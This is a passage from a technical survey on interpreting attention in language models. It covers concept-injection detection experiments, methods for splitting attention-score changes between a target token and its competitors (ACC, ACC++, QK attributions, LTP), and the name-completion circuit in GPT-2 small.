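Zou and colleagues tested the key and query parts of a score change by removing each from a whole row. Their prompt states that a researcher may have injected a pattern into the model's internal state, then lists ten labeled candidate tokens. In an injected run, they add a concept vector to the hidden state at one candidate. A clean run uses the same text with no vector added. The model should answer with the label of the altered candidate or with "none". They take the highest-scoring of these eleven answers at the first output position, so the model cannot use its own earlier output as evidence.

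To make a concept vector, Zou and colleagues take the model's activation at the end of "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtract the average activation over many English words. The injected vectors are three times as long as the existing activation in Qwen3-4B, six times in Llama 3.1 8B and five times in Gemma 3 12B. They chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model and kept the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately, so the results describe concepts selected because the models could detect them.

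On held-out tests, the models named the right candidate in an average of 54% of injected runs with digit labels, 44% with letters and 66% with words. Random guessing among the ten candidates would be right 10% of the time. In clean runs, the models correctly answered "none" 89%, 63% and 88% of the time. When Zou and colleagues injected random directions of the same length, the models named the right candidate in only 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% of runs with ordered digit labels, so the size of the change alone does not explain the result.

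The next test used the 32 heads in each model whose outputs most increased reports of a change. Copying these outputs from injected runs into clean runs raised the share of answers that named a position from 11% to 42% in Qwen3-4B, from 37% to 69% in Llama and from 12% to 63% in Gemma.

Zou and colleagues split each score change into a query part and a key part, which includes the product of the key and query changes. They subtracted one part at a time from the row of scores at the end of the prompt in all 32 heads, and let the model compute the rest. They did this for 100 concepts the models had located well and 100 they had located poorly, with 30,000 trials for each set in each model. The KL columns show how far each removal moved the attention weights.

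| Model and concepts | Accuracy, nothing removed | Query part removed | Key part removed | KL, query part removed | KL, key part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, located well | 48.3% | 43.6% | 32.1% | 0.035 | 0.158 |
| Qwen3-4B, located poorly | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, located well | 69.3% | 67.3% | 65.4% | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, located poorly | 21.0% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 0.008 | 0.027 |
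| Gemma 3 12B, located well | 83.7% | 83.1% | 58.2% | 0.121 | 0.398 |
| Gemma 3 12B, located poorly | 18.3% | 17.4% | 6.5% | 0.028 | 0.102 |

Removing the key part did more damage than removing the query part in every row, but the size of the difference varies. For well-located concepts in Gemma, removing the key part caused a drop of 25 percentage points, against less than 1 for the query part. In Llama the drops were 4 points and 2, so neither part had much effect on the answer. The key part also includes the product of the two changes, which affects the comparison in Gemma, where the injection changed the query by about a quarter of its length.

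Splitting score changes into key and query parts is not the same as splitting them between the target and its competitors. In the toy example, where queries and keys are single numbers, each score change divides as follows.

| Token | Key part | Query part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Rival | +1.5 | +0.5 | +2 |
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rows of this table separate the target from its competitors, and the columns separate the key part from the query part. In this example, removing the key part would undo most of the rival's rise and none of the target's, while removing the query part would undo all of the target's rise and a quarter of the rival's. In other examples, the key part could affect only the target.

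The split of the effect between keys and query also depends on which changes first, even in log-odds, because the query affects both the target's score and the competitor term. In the toy example, the new query adds 0.612 to the target's log-odds if it changes before the keys and 0.078 if it changes after them.

Zou and colleagues provide some evidence about where the keys changed. The attention heads they studied read the effect of an injection mainly at the token just after the altered candidate. Among the ten tokens that follow the candidates, they measured how much of the main pattern in the key part fell on the correct token with a consistent sign. For well-located concepts, this was 0.88 in Qwen3-4B, 0.69 in Llama and 0.88 in Gemma, compared with 0.32 if the change had spread evenly. The key part raised that token's score by an average of 1.70, 0.68 and 2.14, respectively.

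These figures suggest that much of the key part was on the target's side. But they cover only ten tokens in a much longer row, and the removal experiment changed the entire row. Zou and colleagues say the experiment therefore cannot establish a causal role for those ten positions. A direct test would use four edits to the same saved row, subtracting the key part from the target's score alone, then from the competitors' scores alone, and repeating both for the query part.

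### Separating attention changes from value changes

Mixed rows explain a change in attention, but the intervention may also change the values. The two changes combine in the head's output, and Huang and colleagues give an exact way to separate them. Let p_j and v_j be the old weight and value of token j, p'_j its new weight, and ε_j the change in its value. The change in the head's output is then the sum of three parts:

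- the attention part, Σ(p'_j − p_j)v_j,
- the value part, Σ p_j ε_j, and
- the interaction, Σ(p'_j − p_j)ε_j.

Multiplying out the new output, Σ p'_j(v_j + ε_j), and subtracting the old one gives these three sums, with no approximation. Huang and colleagues subtract the head's old output y from each value in the attention part. This leaves the total unchanged, because the changes in the weights sum to zero, and makes the individual terms easier to interpret, because a token that gains attention then contributes only if its value differs from y.

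The mixed rows split the attention part further. Suppose the toy target's value also falls from 1 to 0.8 in the intervened run. If we use the Shapley average to divide the attention part between the two sides, the head's output changes as follows.

| Part | Change in head output |
|---|---|
| Target's score | +0.377 |
| Competitors' scores | −0.798 |
| Values | −0.133 |
| Interaction of attention and values | +0.035 |
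| Total | −0.518 |

The parts sum to the total, within rounding. Zou and colleagues' version combines the last two parts into a single value term of −0.098.

They removed these terms from the same 32 heads at the end of the prompt, again using well-located concepts.

| Model | Accuracy, nothing removed | Attention term removed | Value term removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 38.8% | 4.4% | 1.4% |
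| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.3% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 49.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.7% | 74.1% | 13.9% | 2.6% |

In all three models, the change in values affected the answer far more than the change in attention did. A full account of the scores would therefore explain only a small part of how these heads affect the answer.

The attention term may still understate the role of attention. In Gemma, subtracting the whole attention term from the output left accuracy at 74.1%, but subtracting only the key part of the scores before softmax lowered it to 58.2%. In Qwen3-4B, the same two interventions gave 38.8% and 32.1%. The likely reason is that an injection moves attention towards tokens whose values it has also changed. Subtracting the attention term leaves this interaction in the output, because Zou and colleagues count it with the values, whereas editing the scores removes much of it.

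Huang and colleagues measured this interaction directly by replacing keys and values. They paired prompts that had the same number of tokens but different answers, and kept the query from the first prompt. For each of eight spans of text, they replaced only the keys, only the values, or both with those from the second prompt. They did this for 32 prompt pairs in each of six combinations of model, task and layer, for 4,608 patched runs. The interaction is the effect on the answer of replacing both, minus the sum of the two separate effects.

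Multiplying the head-level interaction by the gradient of the answer measure gave predictions that correlated with the measured interactions at 0.997 or higher in every setting. At layer 21 of the larger model, adding the separate estimates for keys and values was less accurate than predicting no effect. The tests cover only two sizes of Qwen2.5. They show that the arithmetic predicts the effect of an edit well, but the smaller model answered just 47% of the two-choice retrieval questions correctly, so its retrieval results are weak evidence of how a model solves the task.

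### Controls

The researcher should repeat the four cells with a second reference. If the part of the change attributed to the target's own score has a different sign under the two references, the experiment supports a claim about the total change but not about whether the target's score or the competing scores caused it.

In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) use a reference in a similar way at the model's output. They copied the hidden state at the end of one short story into another and measured which place the model named as the answer. Because an intervention can raise the scores of all the places at once, they subtracted the change in score for a place that none of their hypotheses predicted. They rotated which place served as the reference across prompts, so that the model's general preference for one place could not look like an effect. An attention experiment could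 similarly rotate tokens through the roles of target, rival and reference.

**Random competitors.** Suppose a researcher raises one competitor's score and concludes that this particular competitor took attention from the target. Raising a random competitor's score by the same amount is a weak control for the target's weight, because under softmax the target loses the same weight whenever the two competitors start with equal weights. The control is useful for the head's output and the model's answer, which also depend on the competitor's value vector.

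Shuffling the actual score changes among the competitors tests whether those changes occurred at tokens that already had attention. In the toy row, moving the rival's rise of 2 to the first token changes the competitors' part of the log-odds from −1.735 to −1.

Changing the donor prompt can test whether the particular tokens matter. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses donor prompts that follow the same rule but contain different random tokens. Any effect that remains must come from something that doesn't depend on the particular tokens.

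When one head is edited, the rest of the model after it normally recomputes, and later heads may amplify the change or compensate for it. To measure the direct effect, a researcher can rerun each cell with the other heads' outputs fixed at their base values, as Wang and colleagues did when they traced the effect of one head on another. The difference between the two results is the part of the effect that passes through other heads.

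Kale and colleagues used two versions of this test. They inserted the changes in a few heads' outputs into an otherwise unmodified run to see whether those heads were sufficient. They also held all of a layer's heads at their original outputs to see what remained without those heads' changes.

The choice of heads also needs a control, because a search over hundreds of heads will find some that seem to have an effect by chance. Gandikota and colleagues ranked heads on 200 pairs of prompts, chose how many to patch on another 100 and tested them on 500 new pairs. They compared each set with random heads from the same layers. Patching the outputs of their 16 best heads produced the predicted answer in 85.9% of cases, while patching random heads did so in at most 0.1%.

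Softmax gives every mixed row valid weights, but the model may never produce that combination of scores, and later layers may respond to it oddly. Kale and colleagues limit this problem by using only replacement activations that the same model produced on a matched prompt, and by tracking how far the edited run moves from natural ones. For mixed rows, a researcher can check whether the largest weight and the length of the head's output vector fall within their usual ranges on ordinary text.

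As a further check, Huang and colleagues repeated some of their edits at 10% and 50% of full strength. In the toy row, scaling both score changes to 10% cuts the interaction in the target's weight from 0.050 to about 0.001. If each side's effect keeps the same sign at every strength, the result is less likely to come from an unusual response to the full edit.

Patching one row of scores can miss what the original intervention did in earlier layers. Huang and colleagues reordered the examples in prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B and separated the effect of the tokens' new positions from the effect of their recomputed features. Position accounted for all of the change in the attention output in the first layer, but the recomputed features accounted for 94% to 98% of it at layers 14 and 21. A patch that only shifted the keys' positions would therefore miss most of the change at those two layers, while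 scores saved from the reordered run include it.

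## Which upstream components caused each part?

Mixed rows show how much of a change in attention came from the target's score and how much from competing scores, but not which earlier heads and feed-forward blocks produced those scores. To find that out, a researcher has to split each score among the components that wrote the vectors it was computed from. This split is exact, but a component's effect on the target's weight is harder to determine, because softmax makes it depend on what the component did to every other score in the row.

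### Splitting a score among components

Let x be the residual stream at the receiving position and y_j the residual stream at source token j. Multiplying a head's query matrix by its key matrix and dividing by √d gives a single query-key matrix, M, and the attention score is

s_j = xᵀMy_j.

This expression is bilinear, so it is linear in x when y_j is fixed and linear in y_j when x is fixed. Since x is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components at the receiving position, s_j is a sum of terms x_aᵀMy_j, one for each component a. The source token's vector y_j splits in the same way, and splitting both vectors gives one term for every pair of components, one writing at the receiving position and the other at the source token.

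Each of these three splits accounts for the whole score, so adding terms from different splits can count the same contribution twice. If a head gives a token a score of 2 because the query matches names and the token is a name, the query-side split can credit the full 2 to the component that made the query match names, and the key-side split can credit the full 2 to the component that marked the token as a name.

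Some models add a bias vector to queries and keys, and many rotate them to represent position. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* shows how to move both operations into x and y_j, so that one matrix per head works for every pair of positions. The derivation assumes that the query and key matrices have full rank, and measurements in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B support this assumption. Normalisation does not fit this scheme. It is usually handled by holding the length of x at its measured value, which makes the split linear but leaves out any effect a component has through the length.

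### Why the target's score alone can mislead

A natural next step is to rank components by how much each adds to the target's score. Suppose two components, A and B, write at the receiving position and together produce the base row of the toy example.

| Component | Target | Rival | First token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A supplies the target's entire score. Without B, the row would be (2, 3, 0) and the target's weight would fall from 0.665 to 0.259. Without A, the row would be (0, −2, 0) and the weight would fall to 0.468. Removing B therefore lowers the target's weight about twice as much as removing A, even though B adds nothing to the target's score. B could be a head that adds to the query a direction pointing away from the rival's key, which is one way the S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small might work.

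Ranking components by their contribution to the target's score can also overstate a component's importance. A component that adds 1.5 to every score in the row would rank high, but removing it would not change the attention weights.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, measure how strongly one component affects a later head. They compute the standard deviation of the component's key-side contributions to all the scores in the head's row, which is zero when the component adds the same amount to every score. To test the measure, they removed each component's output from the input to the later attention layers and recorded how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. In Pythia-6.9B, the rank correlation between the measure and this drop in performance was 0.86 among components of the same layer. This is good evidence that the spread of a component's contributions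 tracks its importance in general. But the standard deviation doesn't show whether the component helped the target or a competitor, and it counts tokens with almost no attention as much as the target.

Chen and colleagues also pass credit for the model's answer backwards through the network, using a procedure called UNPACK that relies on single scores. UNPACK keeps the attention weights at their measured values, gives each source token a share of the head's credit, and divides that share among earlier components in proportion to their contributions to that token's score. The results on the prompts about Mary and John show a weakness of this approach. First-layer components received a lot of credit on every prompt, including matched prompts with three different names. The heads in layers 2 to 6 that Wang and colleagues had identified appeared among the relevant inputs 30 to 70 percentage points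 less often on those matched prompts than on prompts with a repeated name, while the first-layer components appeared about as often on both. Chen and colleagues compare the first-layer components to a bias term. Contributions that are the same for every token in a row would produce this pattern, but comparing the two sets of prompts does not test whether the first-layer contributions are uniform.

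### Attention-causal communication

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) use a single forward pass to try to explain why a head attends to a particular token in a particular prompt. Their method, attention-causal communication (ACC), searches for the fewest upstream components and the smallest subspace (a set of directions in the residual stream) such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace.

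There are infinitely many subspaces to search. Franco and Crovella narrow them down with the singular value decomposition of the query-key matrix, which writes M as a sum of simple terms σ_k u_k v_kᵀ. The score becomes

s_j = Σ_k σ_k (x·u_k)(v_k·y_j).

Each term, or channel, multiplies the amount of direction u_k at the receiving position by the amount of direction v_k at the source token, then scales the product by σ_k. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 channels. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) found that a few channels typically account for most of a score in that model.

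The channels would be an arbitrary choice if they had no connection to the features the model uses. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tested this connection in a toy model whose features were known. They trained the model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, with an attention head that should attend whenever one chosen feature appeared at the receiving position and another at the source token. The trained head's matrix had one large singular value, whose two singular vectors lined up with the two features. In a larger run with 100 features and 20 chosen pairs, the singular vectors lined up with all 20 pairs. They also prove that the match is exact for a single pair if the features spread evenly in all directions, and approximate if the features overlap only a little. Features can't be observed directly in real models, so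 the evidence there is indirect. If the singular vectors match features, scores should come from only a few channels, and they found this in GPT-2 and Pythia.

Softmax is the second obstacle, because it isn't linear. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a one-page summary of the method, replace it with a quantity they call relative attention, which is the target's score minus the mean of the competitors' scores:

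relative attention = s_t − (1/(N−1)) Σ_{j≠t} s_j,

where N is the number of source tokens. This is the competitors' mean from the earlier table of references. It is linear in the scores, so it splits exactly among channels and components. ACC first finds the smallest set of channels whose contributions add up to the total relative attention. It then finds the smallest set of components whose contributions to those channels add up to the same total.

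In the toy matrix, A contributes 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 to the target's relative attention and B contributes 0 − (−1) = 1, so B now ranks first. Relative attention thus corrects the worst error of ranking by the target's score. It is also always positive when the target's weight is above 1/N, the weight the target would have if the head attended equally to everything.

A target with positive relative attention can still have less than a uniform share of the weight. In the row (2, 3, 0), the target's relative attention is 0.5, but its weight is 0.259, which is below one third. This is the drawback of the unweighted mean described earlier, and it grows with row length. If the target's competitors were the rival and 998 background tokens with little weight, B would still lower the rival's score by 2 but would contribute only about 0.002 to the target's relative attention.

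Some of the signals that Franco and Crovella found control attention to the first token, the sink. Components write these signals at the source token in GPT-2 small and at the receiving position in Gemma-2 2B. Since the sink competes with every other token in an attention row, its score often matters when explaining another token's weight, and the components that set that score may write at either position.

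### Scoring whole rows with ACC++

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduced ACC++, the successor to ACC, in 2026. ACC++ replaces relative attention with the actual attention weight and explains one head's attention to one target in five steps.

1. Choose a head, a receiving position and a target with a large weight.
2. List the candidate signals. Each candidate is one upstream component writing along one of the head's channels. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about 7,500 candidates.
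3. Build a contribution matrix C with a row for each candidate and a column for each source token. The entry C_ij is the amount that candidate i adds to the score of token j, so each column adds up to that token's score.
4. Score each candidate by its effect on the target's weight, using integrated gradients.
5. Remove the highest-scoring candidate, recompute the weights with softmax, and repeat until the target's weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.

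ACC chose channels and components separately. ACC++ treats each channel-component pair as its own candidate, so it can keep one component's signal along a channel while dropping another's.

The path for the integrated gradients runs from a row of zeros, where every token has the same weight, to the real row. If α goes from 0 to 1, the scores at each point are α times the real scores, and p_j(α) is the weight of token j there. The score of candidate i is

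IG_i = ∫₀¹ p_t(α) (C_it − Σ_j C_ij p_j(α)) dα.

The bracket comes from the softmax derivative. It is what the candidate adds to the target's score minus the attention-weighted average of what it adds to each score in the row. A candidate that adds the same amount to every score therefore gets exactly zero, and one that only lowers the scores of strong competitors gets a positive number. ACC++ approximates the integral with 64 steps.

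The table below applies the formula to the toy matrix, treating A and B as the only candidates.

| Component | Added to target's score | Relative attention | Integrated gradients | Target's weight without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 0.034 | 0.468 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.298 | 0.259 |

The two integrated gradients (IG) values add up to 0.332, which is the target's weight of 0.665 minus the one third it has at the start of the path. IG ranks B far above A, but removing A alone lowers the target's weight by 0.197, much more than A's IG value of 0.034. IG averages over a path on which both contributions grow together, whereas removing A shows what B does alone. Both figures are correct, but a small IG value is weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

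The integral also splits by column, which separates the effect of the target's own score from the effect of competing scores. The target's column contributes ∫ p_t(1 − p_t) C_it dα, and the other columns contribute the rest.

| Component | Through the target's score | Through the competitors' scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.481 | −0.447 | +0.034 |
| B | 0 | +0.298 | +0.298 |

A raises the target's score, but it raises the rival's more, and the two effects nearly cancel. ACC++ reports only the totals. The column split depends on the reference, as it does for any change. For example, adding 1 to every entry in A's row and subtracting 1 from every entry in B's leaves the scores and both totals unchanged, but changes A's parts to +0.722 and −0.688.

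#### The threshold

The paper sets the threshold at k/N, with k between 1.5 and 2.5. This range comes from plots of N times the attention weight in three models, where a bend in the curve separates the many near-uniform weights from the few large ones. For the toy row, k = 1.5 gives a threshold of 0.5. Removing B lowers the target's weight to 0.259, so the search stops and the explanation is B alone. With k = 2.5, the threshold would be 0.833 and the target's weight would already be below it, so ACC++ would not trace this head.

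The search stops as soon as the weight crosses the threshold, so it can leave out components that have the same effect as the ones it found. If four components contribute equally and removing two is enough, it won't report the other two. The search is also greedy and doesn't update the IG scores as it removes candidates, so it may miss a smaller set. Because it starts from a token that the head attends to, it can't directly explain why a head ignores a token. To explain a loss of attention, a researcher would have to trace the token that gained it.

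#### Two searches

ACC++ searches separately for signals at the receiving position and at the source tokens. The first search removes a signal from x, and so from the query. The second keeps the query fixed and removes a component's output along a channel from every source token at once. For example, if an earlier head marks both names in a sentence, this erases both marks. An edge from the second search may therefore come from the component's effect on the target's key, a competitor's key, or several keys. Each column of the contribution matrix belongs to one source token, so the relevant row shows which keys the component affected.

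### Smaller graphs

ACC++ traces a whole circuit by starting with the components that directly affect the model's answer, explaining each head among them, and repeating the process for the heads that supplied the signals. This produces a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are signals. The paper compares the average size of these graphs with that of ACC's graphs on three tasks: completing sentences such as the one about Mary and John with the right name, completing a span of years with a later year, and choosing a pronoun that fits a name.

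| Task | Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Names | GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Names | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Pronouns | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Pronouns | GPT-2 small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| Pronouns | Pythia-160M | 63 | 33 | 132 | 52 |
| Years | GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
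| Years | Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |

The graphs shrink in every case, by far the most in Gemma. The paper concludes that many of ACC's components were spurious, since the attention still falls below the threshold even when they are left in. That conclusion holds for the attention weights as ACC++ defines the problem. But we can't credit the reduction to a better treatment of competition, because ACC++ changed the candidates and the objective at the same time. Running the new candidates with the old objective, relative attention, would separate the two effects.

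A smaller graph is not necessarily more accurate. Measured against previously published circuits, ACC++ was about as accurate as ACC with far fewer parts. This makes its results easier to read, but the comparison doesn't show that the dropped parts had no role. The remaining signals do matter to the model's output. Removing them changed performance on the name task much more than removing random signals did, even though it barely changed the residual stream (the cosine similarity between the stream before and after removal was about 0.99).

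The traces can add detail to older circuits. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", GPT-2 small should answer "Kelly". Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and head 8.6, one of the S-Inhibition Heads, writes the same feature at the final word. Name Mover 9.9 then attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the answer is the first name instead, head 9.9 receives different signals. The paper describes head 8.6 as suppressing "Jack", but a matching signal could equally work by raising the score of "Kelly", and the trace doesn't distinguish the two. The labels are also uncertain, since in automated tests 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

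ACC++ can identify a feed-forward block as the source of a signal, but not what caused the block to write it.

### Assigning a change to components

ACC++ explains attention within one run, but a contribution matrix can also break down the change in scores from one run to another by upstream component. Suppose an intervention changes only the query and moves the toy row from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 3, 0). Two heads, D and E, change their outputs at the receiving position. D's change adds 1 to the target's score and 3 to the rival's, and E's change subtracts 1 from the rival's.

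The change in the target's score is the sum of the components' contributions, so D gets +1 and E gets 0. The competitor term is not linear, so dividing its change among components requires a convention. One option is to apply integrated gradients to that term alone. On a straight path from the old competing scores to the new ones, the rival's average share of the competing weight is 0.868, so this method multiplies each component's contribution to the change in the rival's score by 0.868.

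| Head | Target's part of log-odds | Competitors' part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | +1 | −2.603 | −1.603 |
| E | 0 | +0.868 | +0.868 |
| Both | +1 | −1.735 | −0.735 |

The bottom row is the earlier log-odds split. D raised the target's own score but lowered its log-odds the most, because it raised the rival's score by more. E's only effect was to lower the rival's score. A list of contributions to the target's score would have shown D as the only component that raised it and left E out.

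If the keys changed as well, Zou and colleagues' formula divides each score change into a query part and a key part. The researcher then divides the query part among the components that write at the receiving position, and the key part among the components that write at each source token. If the length of the normalised vector differs between the runs, that difference needs its own row in the matrix. The researcher also has to subtract the chosen reference from every component's row.

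### Feature pairs

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits scores among features instead of components. The features come from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a residual vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often describe what such a feature responds to.

The QK attributions method writes x and y_j as sums of features plus a bias and a leftover error, then multiplies the two sums out. Each resulting term pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature, and the terms add up to the attention score. The researcher ranks the terms by size and reads their features' labels.

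Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs froze the attention weights, so they often couldn't explain why a head attended to a particular token. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the old graph showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sally" because it had attended to "Sally". The feature pairs show why it attended there. The relevant heads attend to names in general, and also specifically to names of aunts and uncles. When the name is "Aunt Mary Sue" and the prompt ends in "Aunt Mary", two kinds of match contribute independently. Features for "Mary" in the query match features for "the token after Mary" in the key, and features for names of aunts and uncles match each other. Feature pairs can also lower a token's score. When the model checks whether a banana is yellow, pairs of banana and yellow features raise the scores of some heads and lower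 the scores of others, and pairs of banana and red features do the reverse.

Kamath and colleagues say that the method does not directly explain the attention pattern, because the pattern also depends on competition between positions. Understanding why a head attended to one token may require knowing why it did not attend to others. The method produces a list of terms for every position, including negative terms, but the researchers had no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory effects, so a person has to look for them. In the toy row, B's contribution appears only as a term of −2 in the rival's list. In a prompt with 1,000 tokens, such a term could be in any of 1,000 lists.

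The features can also miss part of the computation. Some of it can be in the error they leave unexplained, as happened when Kamath and colleagues tried to trace how the model marks an answer option as correct. With rotary position embeddings, a score also depends partly on position information that the residual stream does not contain. Kamath and colleagues left position out of the Sally example, although a head that can choose between several names with titles should probably prefer the most recent.

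ACC++ partly solves the problem of inhibition, because its ranking credits signals that only lower competing scores. The formula requires only that the rows of C add up to the scores, so the rows could be query-side features instead of components and channels, with one more row for the error. A researcher could then sort features by their effect on the target's weight and use the columns to see which token each feature acted on. *Copy Suppression*, described earlier, does something similar for one named competitor by decomposing the difference between two scores.

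Another option is to split the model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks the query, key and value matrices of a small model into subcomponents and studies which ones act together. For example, two subcomponents of the key matrix have overlapping roles and tend to matter alongside the same value subcomponents. The analysis covers interactions within attention layers but not yet between them.

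### Passing credit back through softmax

The methods so far examine one head at a time. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) scores every head, neuron and input token with one forward and one backward pass. The method starts from the direction in the final layer that represents the answer and passes it backwards through the network, converting it at each block into the direction that would have contributed to the answer at that point. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the direction that reaches it.

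At an attention head, the direction splits into a query path, a key path and a value path. The value path is linear if the weights stay fixed. For the query and key paths, Jantsch and colleagues replace softmax with a first-order approximation. Each source token j gets a number

δ_j = p_j (v_j − y)·g,

where v_j is the token's value, y is the attention-weighted average of the values in the row, and g is the direction coming back from the layers above. A component that adds c_j to the score of each token then gets Σ_j δ_j c_j, before weighting. The δ_j in a row add up to zero, so a uniform contribution gets no credit, and a component can get credit for lowering a competitor's score. In this respect, the rule treats competition correctly.

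The approximation holds only near the measured scores. If the toy tokens have values of 1, −1 and 0, as before, and g is 1, the head's output is 0.421 and the three values of δ are 0.385, −0.348 and −0.038.

| Component | Credit from the rule | Output lost by removing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.272 | 0.016 |
| B | +0.695 | 0.866 |

The rule scores B roughly correctly but gives A a substantial negative score, although removing A would barely change the output. Like attribution patching, the rule also underrates the components that feed a saturated head, because every δ_j there is close to zero.

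The approximation also loses part of the total, because Jantsch and colleagues drop a constant term in the linear version of softmax that belongs to no component. On 200 factual prompts, they found that about 2.3% of the credit was lost at each layer. At the input, the average gap between the summed scores and the answer's logit, on a normalised scale where 0 means the scores add up exactly, was 0.73 for LTP, compared with 1.01 for multiplying each input by its gradient and 6.59 for the plain gradient. In a model with 32 layers, such as Llama-3.1-8B, a loss of 2.3% per layer comes to about 0.73, which suggests that the two figures describe the same loss. LTP is better than the gradient methods by this measure, but its scores are better read as a ranking than as shares of the answer.

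The method ranks heads fairly well. Jantsch and colleagues compared it with real activation patching on the name task for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads, and their scores had a correlation of 0.80. Among the heads with a clear causal effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed. Over all heads, the rank correlation was only 0.39, which they attribute to the roughly 900 heads with effects close to zero. This agreement supports the list of important heads, but it doesn't show whether each head acted on the target's score or the competing scores, because patching mixes the two.

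The researcher chooses how to divide credit between the value, query and key paths, so a component's credit for steering attention depends partly on that choice. By default, half goes to the value path and a quarter each to the query and key paths. In tests on factual prompts, the best setting for ranking heads and neurons gave about 80% of the credit to the paths that control what the model reads (queries, keys and the gates in feed-forward blocks). The best setting for ranking input words gave 50% to 70% to the paths that carry content.

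LTP starts from the answer's logit and ignores the final softmax. Jantsch and colleagues point out that it therefore misses components that work by lowering the logits of other words, for the same reason that a list of contributions to a target's attention score misses B. They suggest starting from the difference between logits instead, but leave that for future work.

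## What have experiments found about competing scores?

Experiments have found several attention heads whose attention to one token depends heavily on the scores of other tokens. None of the experiments below ran all four combinations of old and new target scores with old and new competing scores, so each one's contribution usually has to be inferred from the weights, the kind of edit, or the edited component's output.

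### The repeated name in GPT-2 small

The best-known case is the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022 for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of their prompts, and the average logit difference is 3.56. The circuit's four S-Inhibition Heads, which contribute to the Name Movers' queries, attend mainly to the second "John".

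Wang and colleagues found that the output of the S-Inhibition Heads contains a token signal, which identifies the repeated name, and a position signal, which indicates where that name first occurred. To separate the signals, they replaced the heads' output with output from altered prompts. Putting random names in the same places keeps the position signal but randomizes the token signal. Swapping the first "Mary" and "John" inverts the position signal, and making "Mary" the repeated name inverts both. The table gives the average logit difference for each combination of the two signals.

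| Token signal | Position signal original | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The effects of the two signals are nearly additive. Adding 2.31 for the position signal and 0.99 for the token signal reproduces the six figures with an average error of 7% of the starting value. In this sum, an inverted signal is subtracted and a random token signal counts as zero.

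The column with the original position signal nearly separates the effects of the two names' scores. A random token signal no longer matches "John", so it should stop lowering the score of "John", and the logit difference falls by 1.10. An inverted signal matches "Mary", so it should lower the score of "Mary", and the logit difference falls by another 0.68. On this reading, more of the token signal's effect comes from the competitor, "John", than from the target, "Mary". However, the logit difference also falls when "John" gains weight at the expense of some third word, and the patched output reached every later layer, not only the Name Movers' queries.

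Wang and colleagues report the Name Movers' attention weights but not their scores, so it is harder to say how much of Mary's gain in attention comes from John's lower score. Zhang and Nanda's later measurements put a rough limit on it. With noise added to the second "John", the Name Movers' average weights were 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". If only John's score then dropped to minus infinity, Mary's weight would rise to 0.26/0.79, or 0.33, compared with 0.58 in the clean run. John's score alone can explain at most 0.07 of the 0.32 gain, and the rest requires Mary's score to rise relative to the words that are not names.

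This limit is rough, since the weights are averages over many prompts and noise probably disturbs more than just the S-Inhibition Heads. It still gives some reason to doubt that these heads only lower John's score. A better check needs only the weights from the original patching experiment. If the heads only lower John's score, the ratio of Mary's weight to the weight of an ordinary word such as "store" should be the same before and after the patch.

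Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design prompts that would confuse the model. They added a sentence that mentions "Mary" again, so that both names are repeated. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" in 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence that mentions "John" again had no such effect (the logit difference was 3.64, and the model preferred "John" in 0.4% of prompts). The circuit therefore seems to act against whichever name is repeated, even if it is the right answer. The added sentence also puts new tokens into every row, so the formulas for a fixed set of tokens can't separate the effect of the target's own score from that of competing scores.

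### A head that attends to the predicted word

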